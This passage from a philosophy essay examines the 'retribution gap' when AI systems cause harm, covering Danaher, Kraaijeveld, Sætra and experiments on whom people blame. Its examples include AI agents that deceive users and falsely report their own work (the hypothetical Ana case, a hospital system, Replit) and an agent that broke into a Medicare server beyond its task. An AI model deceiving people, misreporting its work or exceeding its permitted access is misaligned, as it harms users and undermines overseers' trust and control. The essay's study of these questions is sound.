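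Danaher agrees with the retributivist about what justice requires. His gap is between what people want and what is right. He thinks it matters because people who can't get what they want may, for example, punish scapegoats.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the word "gap" misleading. Imagine a village that blames a failed harvest on witchcraft. The villagers want to punish a witch, and since there isn't one, some unpopular neighbour may be in danger. The village needs protection for the neighbour and a better explanation of the harvest, rather than a witch to punish. If Danaher is right about robots, the retribution gap is likewise a danger to manage, and finding someone to punish would not manage it.

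The retributivist's reply assumes that nobody is culpable, so it doesn't cover a machine that is culpable, in whatever sense retributivists require, but can't suffer. Sparrow thought the machines he knew couldn't suffer. A culpable machine like that would deserve a punishment that nobody could carry out, which would be a gap even by the retributivist's own standard. Danaher's argument doesn't establish this kind of gap, because he denies that robots are culpable.

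### What deception changes

Danaher's examples are mostly accidents. He mentions a robot that killed a worker in a German car factory in 2015, and imagines a robot waiter that miscalculates at a bad moment. Neither robot seems to have been trying to hurt anyone.

An AI system that deceives someone looks much more like a culprit, because it seems to have acted on purpose. The log of Ana's agent seems to show both knowledge and intention, which are what Danaher says culpability requires. He can still deny that the agent has real beliefs and intentions, but he has to accept that it has something corresponding to them.

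This makes the anger harder to give up. After a crash, people can often let go of their resentment once they learn that it was an accident. That is an everyday excuse, and they need no theory of mind to accept it. Ana can't excuse the agent this way, because the false message wasn't an accident. To give up her resentment, she would have to accept that the agent is exempt, meaning that it can plan to mislead her and still not be an appropriate target of resentment. Many people will find that hard to believe about something that explains its reasons in fluent English. If there is a retribution gap, people should therefore feel it more strongly after deception than after accidents.

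Deception can also make the people behind an AI system look less culpable, because engineers may seem to be among its victims if it hid its behaviour from them during testing. But by Danaher's test, they could still be reckless or grossly negligent if they had warning, for example because similar systems had lied under similar incentives. Ana's company rewarded its agent for low payouts and then let it report on its own work, so the company can hardly claim it had no warning.

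### Kraaijeveld's debunking argument

The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld argued in 2020 that the desire behind the retribution gap doesn't deserve the authority people give it. He builds on work by another philosopher, Wiegman, about the evolution of anger. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The desire to punish someone for harm by a robot comes from retributive intuitions, the immediate sense that a wrongdoer ought to suffer.
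2. These intuitions present punishment as valuable apart from any good it does.
3. Anger produces them, and humans evolved this kind of anger because punishing had useful consequences, such as deterring attacks and keeping people cooperative.
4. So people would have these intuitions whether or not punishment had any value apart from its consequences.
5. The intuitions are therefore no evidence that it has such value, and can't justify punishing anyone for harm by a robot.

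An argument like this removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If you learn that a restaurant paid your friend to recommend it, the food may still be excellent, but you can no longer rely on your friend's word. Kraaijeveld likewise allows that retribution might be justified on some other basis. But he thinks that until someone provides one, people shouldn't act on their retributive intuitions when a robot causes harm and nobody is to blame.

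Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger with attacks in Arizona after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to a different company, Waymo. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution, but he finds the case suggestive.

People can't simply decide to stop having an intuition, but Kraaijeveld thinks they can gradually change how they respond to it, as some people try to do with unconscious prejudices. They might rehearse a plan until it becomes automatic: "If I learn that a robot has caused harm and I can't identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response."

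One objection to the third step of the debunking argument is that eyesight also evolved because it was useful, and we still trust our eyes. But eyesight was useful because it showed our ancestors what was there, whereas anger could have deterred attackers just as well if nobody had ever deserved to suffer. So the two cases differ, at least on the question of whether suffering is good in itself.

Anger may be more reliable on other questions. Anger directed at random would have been a poor deterrent, so evolution probably made people fairly good at telling who had hurt them and whether it was deliberate. Ana's anger could then be accurate about the lie and the agent's reason for telling it, even if her feeling that someone should suffer for it is no evidence that anyone should. Kraaijeveld's argument is about punishment and leaves open whether resentment can be fitting.

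Kraaijeveld's debunking argument removes the case for satisfying the desire for retribution, but not the retribution gap itself. He suggests that there may be no gap once we understand these intuitions properly. But Danaher defined the gap as a mismatch between what people want and what anyone deserves, and people will still want retribution after a philosopher has explained where the desire comes from. Kraaijeveld himself says that the intuitions remain and that the real problem is what to do with them, which is very close to Danaher's position.

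Even that contribution is small when nobody is culpable, because retributivism already forbids punishment in such cases, and a retributivist can reach Kraaijeveld's conclusion without distrusting the intuition. The argument makes a bigger difference where someone is culpable. As Kraaijeveld recognises, it applies to every use of retributive intuitions, not just to robots. If it works, it weakens the case for making a murderer suffer as much as it weakens the case for making a machine suffer.

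His practical advice is also less helpful when a machine deceives someone. The response he wants people to rehearse applies only when they can't identify anyone to blame. After a lie like the one Ana received, many people will think the agent is the culprit. They would first have to persuade themselves that it isn't, and rehearsing the response won't help them do that.

### When frustrated anger matters politically

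Sætra reaches a similar view of the desire for retribution by drawing on Thomas Hobbes, who cared above all about preventing violent disorder. Hobbes held that punishment should correct behaviour and give people good incentives, and never satisfy a wish for revenge. On this view, people's desire for retribution gives the state no reason to provide it. Sætra thinks feelings of injustice would matter only if they became strong enough to destabilise the system, because people might then reject the law and seek retribution themselves.

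He also thinks the mismatch is nothing new. A company can go bankrupt while the people everyone considers responsible go unpunished, and societies have accepted this because limited liability has other benefits. They could accept "limited liability machines" in the same way. But Sætra warns that this would create a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. If makers escaped responsibility whenever their machines were unpredictable, they would have a reason to build machines that nobody could understand, or to pretend that nobody could understand the ones they built.

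This is a sensible warning, and a company whose agent deceives people has an even stronger reason to prefer not to know how the agent works. But the comparison with corporations is less reassuring than Sætra makes it sound. When a company does something terrible, people usually decided to do it, even if they are never held legally responsible, but a learning machine may do something terrible without anyone having decided on it.

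Sætra's test also has the uncomfortable result that a sense of injustice matters only when enough people share it to be destabilising, whether or not it is accurate. Ana, as one customer who has lost 3,000 euros, can't destabilise anything, so her sense of injustice wouldn't matter by itself, but it would if ten million customers shared it, even if they were all mistaken. A government that wants to keep the peace may have to think like this, but it would be an odd reason to give Ana for disregarding her complaint.

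Sætra holds makers and operators responsible for what their machines do, so he could answer that her complaint counts for that reason instead. That would help her against the company, but it would not help a victim who wants someone to suffer when nobody behaved badly. Sætra would say such a victim has no claim to anyone's suffering.

### Gaps that might be welcome

In 2022, six years after proposing the retribution gap, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are good. His article concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she saves, she will feel that she failed the other.

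Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing conflicts between moral obligations to conflicts between desires. If you believe you married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York. A moral obligation you didn't meet can leave the same kind of regret.

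People may cope with a tragic choice by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comfortable but dishonest. They may make the choice and live with it, which can bring lasting guilt and unfair blame from others. Or they may hand the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare everyone else from seeing disturbing material, but some suffer badly from looking at it.

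According to Danaher, handing a choice to a machine causes less distress than handing it to a person, because present machines feel none about what they decide. But people get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine resolved the conflict, rather than tracing responsibility back to whoever used it. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof extends the idea to drone operators and people who watch police body-camera footage, assuming a machine could do the work equally well.

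The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't escape responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide a budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that choosing who should decide is different from deciding. Two farmers who disagree about how to share a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, and they aren't responsible for the line the arbitrator draws. He adds that if a choice is tragic, it may have been unfair to blame the managers in the first place, whichever way they made it.

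This argument does not seem to cover Ana's case. The company owed her the money, and no competing obligation required anyone to lie to her. The only reason to do so was profit. Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral conflict. An agent that gives false reports about its own work is unreliable, and those reports make its unreliability harder to detect.

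Danaher recognises that companies might abuse his argument. Critics accuse Facebook of hiding behind the complexity of its algorithms after it emerged that advertisers could target antisemites. Danaher answers that before people delegate a choice, they should ask openly whether it is really tragic. If Ana's company had asked this about lying to customers to save money, the answer would have been no.

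There may be exceptions when the choice is whether to deceive. Suppose a woman with dementia keeps asking where her husband is. He died years ago, and each time she hears this, she grieves as if for the first time. Her family is torn between honesty and kindness, and asks a care robot to use its judgement. If the robot tells her that he is out for a walk, it deceives her, but this is clearly a tragic choice. Danaher's argument gives the family a reason not to look for someone to blame, since they knew what they were handing over and the robot didn't deceive them.

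Suppose a hospital asks a system to choose between patients according to their age and chances of survival. The system instead favours patients whose insurers pay the most, and reports that it did as the hospital asked. Danaher thinks it can sometimes be useful for a system not to reveal how it weighed the considerations in a tragic choice, because this spares people some of the burden. But this system lied about how it chose, rather than just withholding its reasoning. The hospital asked it to choose between patients' competing needs, and never agreed to let it choose by how much their insurers pay. So the fact that the original choice was tragic gives nobody a reason to welcome a gap in responsibility for what the system did.

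## Whom people blame and want to punish: the experiments

Danaher's argument depends on the prediction that when a machine causes harm, ordinary people will look for a culprit and want to punish it. The psychology he cites is mostly about human offenders. Researchers have tested the prediction more directly by giving people short vignettes in which a machine does something harmful and asking who is responsible. Most of these experiments measure only blame. Ungless and colleagues point out that there is very little research on whether people want to punish AI.

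### Whether people blame machines

Sparrow thought that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible robot. Kneer and Christen tested this with a story modelled on his example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read that General Smith had sent the aircraft to attack an enemy factory. In one version, the pilot who bombs the soldiers is Woods, an experienced human. In the other, it is EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions. Each participant read one version and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

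Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, especially in Germany, but their average rating of EMEX2 was still above the midpoint of the scale. The Japanese average, taken alone, did not differ significantly from the midpoint. The researchers asked separately about causal responsibility and got different answers, so participants who held EMEX2 morally responsible probably meant more than that it had caused the deaths.

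What a machine is called can affect how much people blame it. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accident reports. In one, a machine at a car plant is moving a sharp metal rod, which pierces a worker's shoulder. They called the machine either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" and changed nothing else. In both of their experiments, each with just over 140 people, participants blamed the "robots" more, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They also credited the robots with more agency, such as the ability to exert self-control, which seems to explain much of the extra blame.

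In a third experiment, 282 people read about a robot that fires its machine gun during a raid, after which a girl dies of her wounds. They blamed a sophisticated robot more than a simple one, with average ratings of 3.53 and 2.95. Both averages were below the neutral point of 4, so people tended to disagree that either robot was to blame. They gave the commanding officer an average of about 5 in both versions.

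People blame an AI system much more if it chooses to do something wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. A second experiment, with just over 50 people for each version of the story, varied who had chosen what:

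| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

In the last version, the AI works out that money could give it more influence over society and decides on its own to hack the banks. Like a scheming system, it has its own goals. Yet participants blamed it no more than the AI that hacked banks to fulfil a harmless request, which suggests they cared whether the AI had chosen the crime but not whether it had also chosen the goal.

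Ana's company chose the goal of low payouts and her agent chose to lie, so this result suggests that many people would blame the agent more than the company. But the user in Carro and Lagnado's story asks for something innocent, whereas Ana's company gave its agent an incentive to lie. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm. They then saw the user as less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI's role did not weaken.

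People still seem to see a machine as less of a cause than a human who does the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI when it was the hacker. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), however, found that violating a norm increased blame as much for machines as for humans. Its three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine both act on their own.

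Averages can hide a disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In one story, an AI system rejects Taylor's application for a software developer job. In others, a hospital's system decides that Taylor is not a critical patient, and in some versions Taylor then dies.

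The researchers asked participants to explain how much they had blamed the system. Some wrote that the system was to blame because it had made the decision, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed its developer and its user. Others wrote that nobody can blame software, and they hardly blamed it at all. A statistical model accounted for about 44 percent of the variation in blame for the system when it included these explanations, and about 3 percent when it did not.

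This is partly circular, because someone who has just given a machine a high rating will naturally explain that the machine is to blame. But the explanations show that some people reject the idea of blaming a machine, as the philosophers who exempt AI systems do, while many others see nothing odd in blaming one.

### Whether blaming the machine spares people

Kneer and Christen found that participants in all three countries held General Smith more responsible for the bombing when he had sent the AI pilot, EMEX2, than when he had sent the human pilot, Woods. The combined responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general did not differ significantly between the two versions, as if the general had taken on the responsibility that EMEX2 was spared. However, they still held him less responsible than they held Woods for the same bombing, so no human in the AI version was held as responsible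 as the human pilot was in the other. If the public blames machines, companies might also get away with more.

Whether blaming a machine more means blaming others less also depends on how researchers ask. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave some participants a plain description of an AI system and others a humanlike one. The humanlike description presented Tay, an AI that decides who gets a vaccine first, as "a tall 30-year-old male" who enjoys hiking and has a dog. When 163 participants rated each party separately, those who read the humanlike description blamed the AI more but did not blame the company, the programmers or the government significantly less.

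In another of Joo's experiments, 101 participants divided responsibility for showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Those who read about "Tony", an AI that likes to play guitar, assigned more to the AI and less to the company than other participants did. But the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so giving more to one party meant giving less to another. Both differences were only just significant on a one-sided test, and the company still received a larger share than the AI.

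Lima and colleagues let participants blame everyone as much as they liked, and found that those who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more. Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed a safety manager equally whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine". In Meier and colleagues' third study, by contrast, more blame for one agent meant less for the other. This may be because the human and machine in that study acted independently, like two drivers in a collision. One driver's fault can be a reason to blame the other less, whereas a developer's fault more often helps explain what the machine did.

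Anger at a machine therefore probably does not always shield the people behind it. The risk seems greater when someone has to divide fault into shares, as the mock jurors did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Ana does not have to do this, so she can be as angry at the company as she likes without being less angry at the agent.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used real money to test whether people are punished less if they delegate to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten visual puzzles. They then decided whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some, the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

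Participants in the algorithm group still added an average of 85 cents when the decision-maker's own work had lost them the bonus, and 1.30 euros when the algorithm had lost it. In the group with human delegates, the corresponding amounts were 73 and 83 cents, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines helps people avoid punishment, but on average participants rewarded decision-makers rather than punishing them, and they gave more when the algorithm had failed.

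The result is also fragile, because a significant difference in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ. The decision-makers did not seem to be using the algorithm to shield themselves, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to it than to a person. The only failure was on a puzzle, which is closer to the honest-error variant of Ana's case than to the original. People may be less generous to a company whose agent lied to them.

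### When the machine lies

Most of these stories involve accidents, crimes or unfair decisions. Kneer (2020), in *Can a robot lie?*, asked 399 people about lying. The lies were not meant to benefit anyone, unlike many of the deceptions that robot designers discuss. Participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive. They called its false statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blamed the robot as much as the human.

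In the bombing story, by contrast, participants held the AI less responsible than the human. Perhaps people more readily see a lie as a machine's own act, because lying takes only words and a purpose. But the two experiments differ in many ways besides deception. The bombing story is about mass killing, and its participants judged moral responsibility, while participants in the other experiment judged blame.

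*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Gillham, 2024) reports on a study that asked people about three kinds of robot deception. Participants accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's deception about its own capabilities. When they found a deception unacceptable, they usually blamed third parties such as developers. The study itself, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, notes that users who discover a robot's concealed abilities could feel betrayed. A hidden ability naturally leads people to ask who built the robot and why they hid the ability, whereas a lie in conversation may seem to come from the robot itself.

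The same people can also blame different parties for different deceptions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. In one scenario, the chatbot supported its answer with references that were probably made up. Thirteen participants held the model responsible, eleven the company and two the user. In another, the chatbot claimed professional authority and gave a licence number. Twenty-two participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody.

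Participants seem to have assigned blame according to how they explained the behaviour. One who blamed the model said it "might have bias", while one who blamed the company thought the company had intentionally made the model do this. Made-up references are a well-known fault of language models, but a false licence number looks more like something a company would want its chatbot to have. One participant thought both the model and the company were responsible, but that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

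The thirteen who chose the model may not all have been blaming it morally. One participant put the behaviour down to "the LLM's nature to respond to input", which explains it much as one might explain why a dog barks. Shi and colleagues also count unintended manipulation, so some of their scenarios may not involve deception. If the chatbot wrote the references without representing them as false, it made an honest error.

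When a chatbot flattered a user by claiming, without evidence, that they were exceptionally intelligent, six participants held the user responsible. One complained that users "just blindly trust" the model. Unlike that user, Ana had no reason to suspect a routine message about her own claim, but some people might well blame her too.

### Whether the blame is resentment

A participant can call a machine blameworthy without being angry at it. If participants' blame worked like resentment in Strawson's sense, they would blame a machine more when its reason for acting showed contempt.

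Lima and colleagues designed their experiments with Taylor to study explanations, but the experiments also test this. The system gave no reason for its decision, an acceptable reason (such as Taylor's lack of experience), or a discriminatory one (such as Taylor being a woman). Participants thought the discriminatory decisions were much less fair, and they blamed the developer and the user more for them. But they blamed the system about as much as they did for the other decisions, with an average effect close to zero across the three experiments.

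Participants seem to have taken the sexist reason as evidence about the people who built and used the system, not as the system's own contempt for women. This is some evidence that their blame of the machine was not resentment, or at least not the kind Strawson describes.

However, a hiring program that gives a single reason is much less like a person than Ana's agent, which considered how to stop her from appealing. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, about a quarter of participants' explanations mentioned what the AI or the user intended or could foresee. People may be more willing to see contempt in a machine that makes plans about them.

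Joo defines blame as a judgement of responsibility and recommends studying anger separately. In the experiment with Tay, the humanlike description made people blame the AI more but did not change how much they liked or trusted it. If they had become angrier at the AI, they would probably have liked it less.

Shi and colleagues' interviews found reactions closer to resentment. Some participants said they felt angry, distrustful or betrayed once they recognised that a reply was manipulative. In one scenario, a chatbot praises a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming at first, then saw a more responsible reply and felt "deceived by the first answer". But the interviews covered feelings and responsibility separately, so they don't show how many participants resented the model itself and how many were angry at the company.

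Recognising manipulation did not always make people angry. Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised it. One described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Strawson would expect their reaction to depend on the relationship. Someone who chats with a program for fun may demand very little honesty from it, but Ana needed the truth about her claim.

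### Whether people want the machine to suffer

An earlier study, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), asked 3,315 Americans directly about punishment and was repeated with another 244. Participants read about an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines had hardly been aware of what they were doing, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average, compared with 1.92 for the humans.

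Many participants must have chosen one of the extremes, because the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, was 1.28. It would have been about 1.1 if the answers had been spread evenly over the four options. The average of 1.42 therefore doesn't mean that most people wanted a moderate punishment. As with blame, people seem to disagree about whether punishing a machine makes sense at all.

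Before reading the story, participants in the machine groups rated what punishing a machine could achieve. On a scale where zero was neutral, their ratings averaged −0.89 for retribution, −0.75 for deterrence, and +0.55 for reform. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for fining or imprisoning them. After reading the story, many of these participants still said they wanted to punish the machine.

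Some participants may have taken "punish" to mean "correct", as some engineers do, but that doesn't seem to be the main explanation for this apparent contradiction. If it were, the people who most believed that machines could reform should also have been the keenest to punish them, and they weren't. Those who thought that punishment could deter a machine or serve as retribution were somewhat keener to punish. So a minority may have wanted retribution and thought it possible, while others wanted to punish without being able to say what it would achieve.

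The survey did not ask whether participants wanted the machine to suffer. In one of Dawtry and Callan's experiments, people thought robots had almost no capacity to feel but still blamed them more than other machines. Someone who thinks a robot feels nothing can want to condemn it or get rid of it, but can hardly expect it to suffer.

In a behavioural experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, described by Ungless and colleagues, participants discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a common fund. They were willing to give up some of their own money if this meant the computer got less, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

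This is stronger evidence than a rating, because punishing the computer cost people money. But it is evidence about unfairness more than deception. Ferdig and Mishra call the program's behaviour "deceit", but an unfair split deceives nobody unless it leads someone to believe something false. People may also have given up the money to refuse a bad deal, without wanting to hurt anything. In similar games, people's skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, rose after unfair offers from humans but not from computers. So people may penalise a computer much as they would a person, but be less upset.

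These findings support part of Danaher's argument. Many people will blame a robot or its makers, at least when a researcher asks them to consider it, but the findings don't show that people would look for a culprit unprompted. There is much less support for his claim that people seek retribution. Kneer and Christen conclude that his hypothesis "seems to be empirically valid", but they asked about responsibility, not punishment.

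Surveys can't support his further claim that neither the robots nor their makers deserve punishment, because that is a moral question. If General Smith deserved as much blame as participants gave him, for example because he shouldn't have sent a machine he couldn't control, there was a suitable human culprit and at least part of the retribution gap disappears.

### From readers to victims

Someone who reads about Ana can be indignant on her behalf, but only she can resent the lie. Most of the experiments therefore measure bystanders' attitudes. They can't show whether a victim would blame the agent more because the lie was aimed at her, or less because she cares more about getting her money back from the company.

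Readers of the stories also know what happened. Carro and Lagnado described each party's contribution explicitly to leave participants in no doubt about it, whereas Jason Lemkin had to guess whether Replit's agent had made up its answer about the rollback or didn't know better. A victim may spend days unsure whether they were lied to, which could weaken their anger or turn it towards a company that won't explain.

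Many victims never find out that they were manipulated. Shi and colleagues asked participants to judge how manipulative the replies were, but only around half recognised some kinds of manipulation, including excessive flattery. People would probably notice less without that prompt. One participant who had missed the flattery said afterwards, "I would have been subtly influenced". Someone who discovers the manipulation alone and much later may feel foolish as well as angry, and may blame themselves.

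People's reactions also change over time. Lemkin was using Replit's agent again within days of accusing it of lying. If a researcher had asked him to rate the agent's blameworthiness from 1 to 7, his answer might have depended on when he was asked.

An experiment could come closer to Ana's situation by having an agent lie to participants about money they had earned, as long as the researchers explained the experiment and paid them afterwards. Participants who discovered the lie could spend some of their money on correcting the agent, which would protect later customers, or on deleting an agent that nobody would use again. Deletion would protect nobody, so people who paid for it would probably have another motive. Some might only want to express condemnation. To find out whether the others wanted the agent to suffer, the researchers would also have to ask them whether they thought it could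 suffer.

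## What happens when people demand a culprit and none is fitting

Many people will blame a machine, or someone connected with it, when a researcher asks them to. Danaher predicted that if people outside the laboratory insist on a culprit and nobody deserves the blame, they may punish scapegoats, they may lose trust in the law, and they may become more willing to listen to opponents of retributive punishment.

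In Ana's story, her company deserves some blame because it rewarded its agent for low payouts. In a careful-company variant, the company forbids lying, tests the agent thoroughly and checks its reports against the claim records, but the agent still finds a way to deceive her. Nobody at the company was reckless or careless, so if Ana wants someone to suffer for the lie, there is no suitable candidate.

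### Scapegoats, by mistake and by design

Scapegoating means directing blame or punishment at a target that doesn't deserve it, and people often do it sincerely believing the target does. If the attackers in Arizona wanted revenge for Elaine Herzberg's death, they made this mistake, because they attacked the wrong company's vans. Ana would make the same mistake if she shouted at a call-centre worker who had never heard of her claim.

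Danaher also worries about people who exploit the desire for a culprit. He cites research suggesting that people blame a robot less if it explains what it is doing, so a company that wanted its machine to take the blame could make it humanlike and keep it from explaining itself. If Ana's agent tells her "I misled you and I'm sorry" without mentioning the payout target, the omission helps the company whether or not anyone planned it.

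Blaming the innocent and excusing the guilty often happen together, but one can happen without the other. If the company fires the call-centre worker over the lie, it does both. If it deletes the agent with a show of outrage, no innocent person suffers, but the managers who set the payout target may escape notice. In the version where the company was careful, deleting the agent this way would excuse nobody, because nobody is guilty. So unless the agent can suffer, the main danger in making it a scapegoat is that guilty people escape blame.

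Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's wrong answer in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt sued, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

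Ungless and colleagues count this as an attempt at "agency laundering", which means using an algorithm to distance oneself from outcomes one is responsible for. The attempt was weak because the chatbot's answer was probably an honest error. Nothing suggests that it served a goal, so the tribunal could treat it like a mistake on any other part of the website. A company whose agent had planned a lie against its instructions could argue more plausibly that the agent was a separate culprit. But the tribunal also reasoned that a customer can't be expected to know which part of a company's website to trust, and that applies to Ana whatever the agent's motive was.

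### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also fall on a human who happened to be nearby. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little real control over a highly automated system may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

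One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made fatal mistakes, and many accounts focused more on those than on how automation had put the pilots in that position.

A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. After the Uber crash that killed Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had apparently been streaming a television show at the wheel. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of drivers. Vasquez may therefore have taken blame that belonged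 to others as well as her own.

Ana's company could create a crumple zone by having one employee approve 400 of the agent's refusals a day. The employee couldn't check that many properly, but would be the first to lose their job when the lie was discovered.

### What trials of animals did for people

Courts have sometimes tried animals. In 1386, a tribunal at Falaise in France sentenced a sow to mutilation and hanging for killing a child. *The art of losing*, a criminal lawyer's essay in the European Review of Books, uses the case to argue that criminal law will invent a blameworthy party if it can't find one. Church authorities also excommunicated insects for destroying crops. In 1916, more than 2,500 people in Tennessee watched the hanging of Mary, an elephant that had killed her trainer, though no court had tried her.

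Scholars disagree about what the trials were for. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that they helped people impose order on a world of frightening accidents. The economist Peter Leeson argues that the Church tried insects and rodents to strengthen belief in its spiritual penalties, because people who feared those penalties were more likely to pay their tithes. Both may be right, because the villagers could have been responding sincerely to distress that the clergy exploited.

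Whatever the motive, a trial could help a family by publicly establishing what had happened to the child and treating the death as serious. The sow did not have to be guilty for this, and a coroner's inquest now does much the same without a defendant. But a verdict against the sow left open who had let a small child come within its reach. A public trial of Ana's agent could go wrong in the same way if it established only that the agent had lied.

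### Trust in the law

Danaher's second prediction relies on work by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban. They hold that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about which acts deserve punishment and how much. If the law departs too far from these intuitions, people lose trust in it and may punish offenders themselves. So if courts keep finding that nobody deserves punishment for what machines do, people could lose respect for the law.

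The prediction is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. Even the attacks in Arizona don't show that anyone was disappointed with the courts. The surveys on punishing machines also make it hard to say which verdict would satisfy people, because some participants wanted to punish the machine and others apparently thought this made no sense.

People have a better reason to lose trust when the law lets guilty people avoid responsibility by blaming a machine. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that resembles Ana's case. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool was wrong 90 percent of the time and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing.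 UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision.

If the allegations are true, there is no retribution gap here, because people knowingly profited from wrong denials. If a court excused them because an algorithm was involved, anger at the court would be a response to a real injustice, and it would be a mistake to treat that anger as a craving for punishment that people ought to outgrow.

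### An opening for other kinds of justice

The third predicted effect assumes that critics of Robinson and Kurzban are right that intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change. In that case, Danaher argues, a growing amount of harm without culprits could unsettle a culture that takes retribution for granted. People who would rather concentrate on reducing harm would then have a chance to persuade others.

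*The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024) favors strict licensing of self-learning robots and compensation without proof of individual negligence, rather than punishing people merely for developing and selling such robots.

But the same shock could just as easily make people more punitive. A government facing an angry public may widen the criminal law so that it covers someone. Danaher himself cites evidence that people are unlikely to support alternatives, such as restorative justice, that ignore what the offender deserves. Restorative justice brings offenders and victims together to repair the harm, so it needs an offender who can take part, and Ana's agent may be unable to.

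### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how people assigned blame when an AI agent did something its developer says it never intended. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

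The agent's break-in raised the same question about whom to be angry with, even though the published accounts don't describe the agent misleading anyone. Breaking into a server is deception only if it makes someone believe something false.

Some people described the break-in as the agent's own act. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* called it a hack that a model carried out "of its own volition". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had climbed a fence, though not a high one, and that nobody had asked it to. But his complaint was about the agent's developers. In the same remarks, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he called the incident a warning about developing the technology without safeguards.

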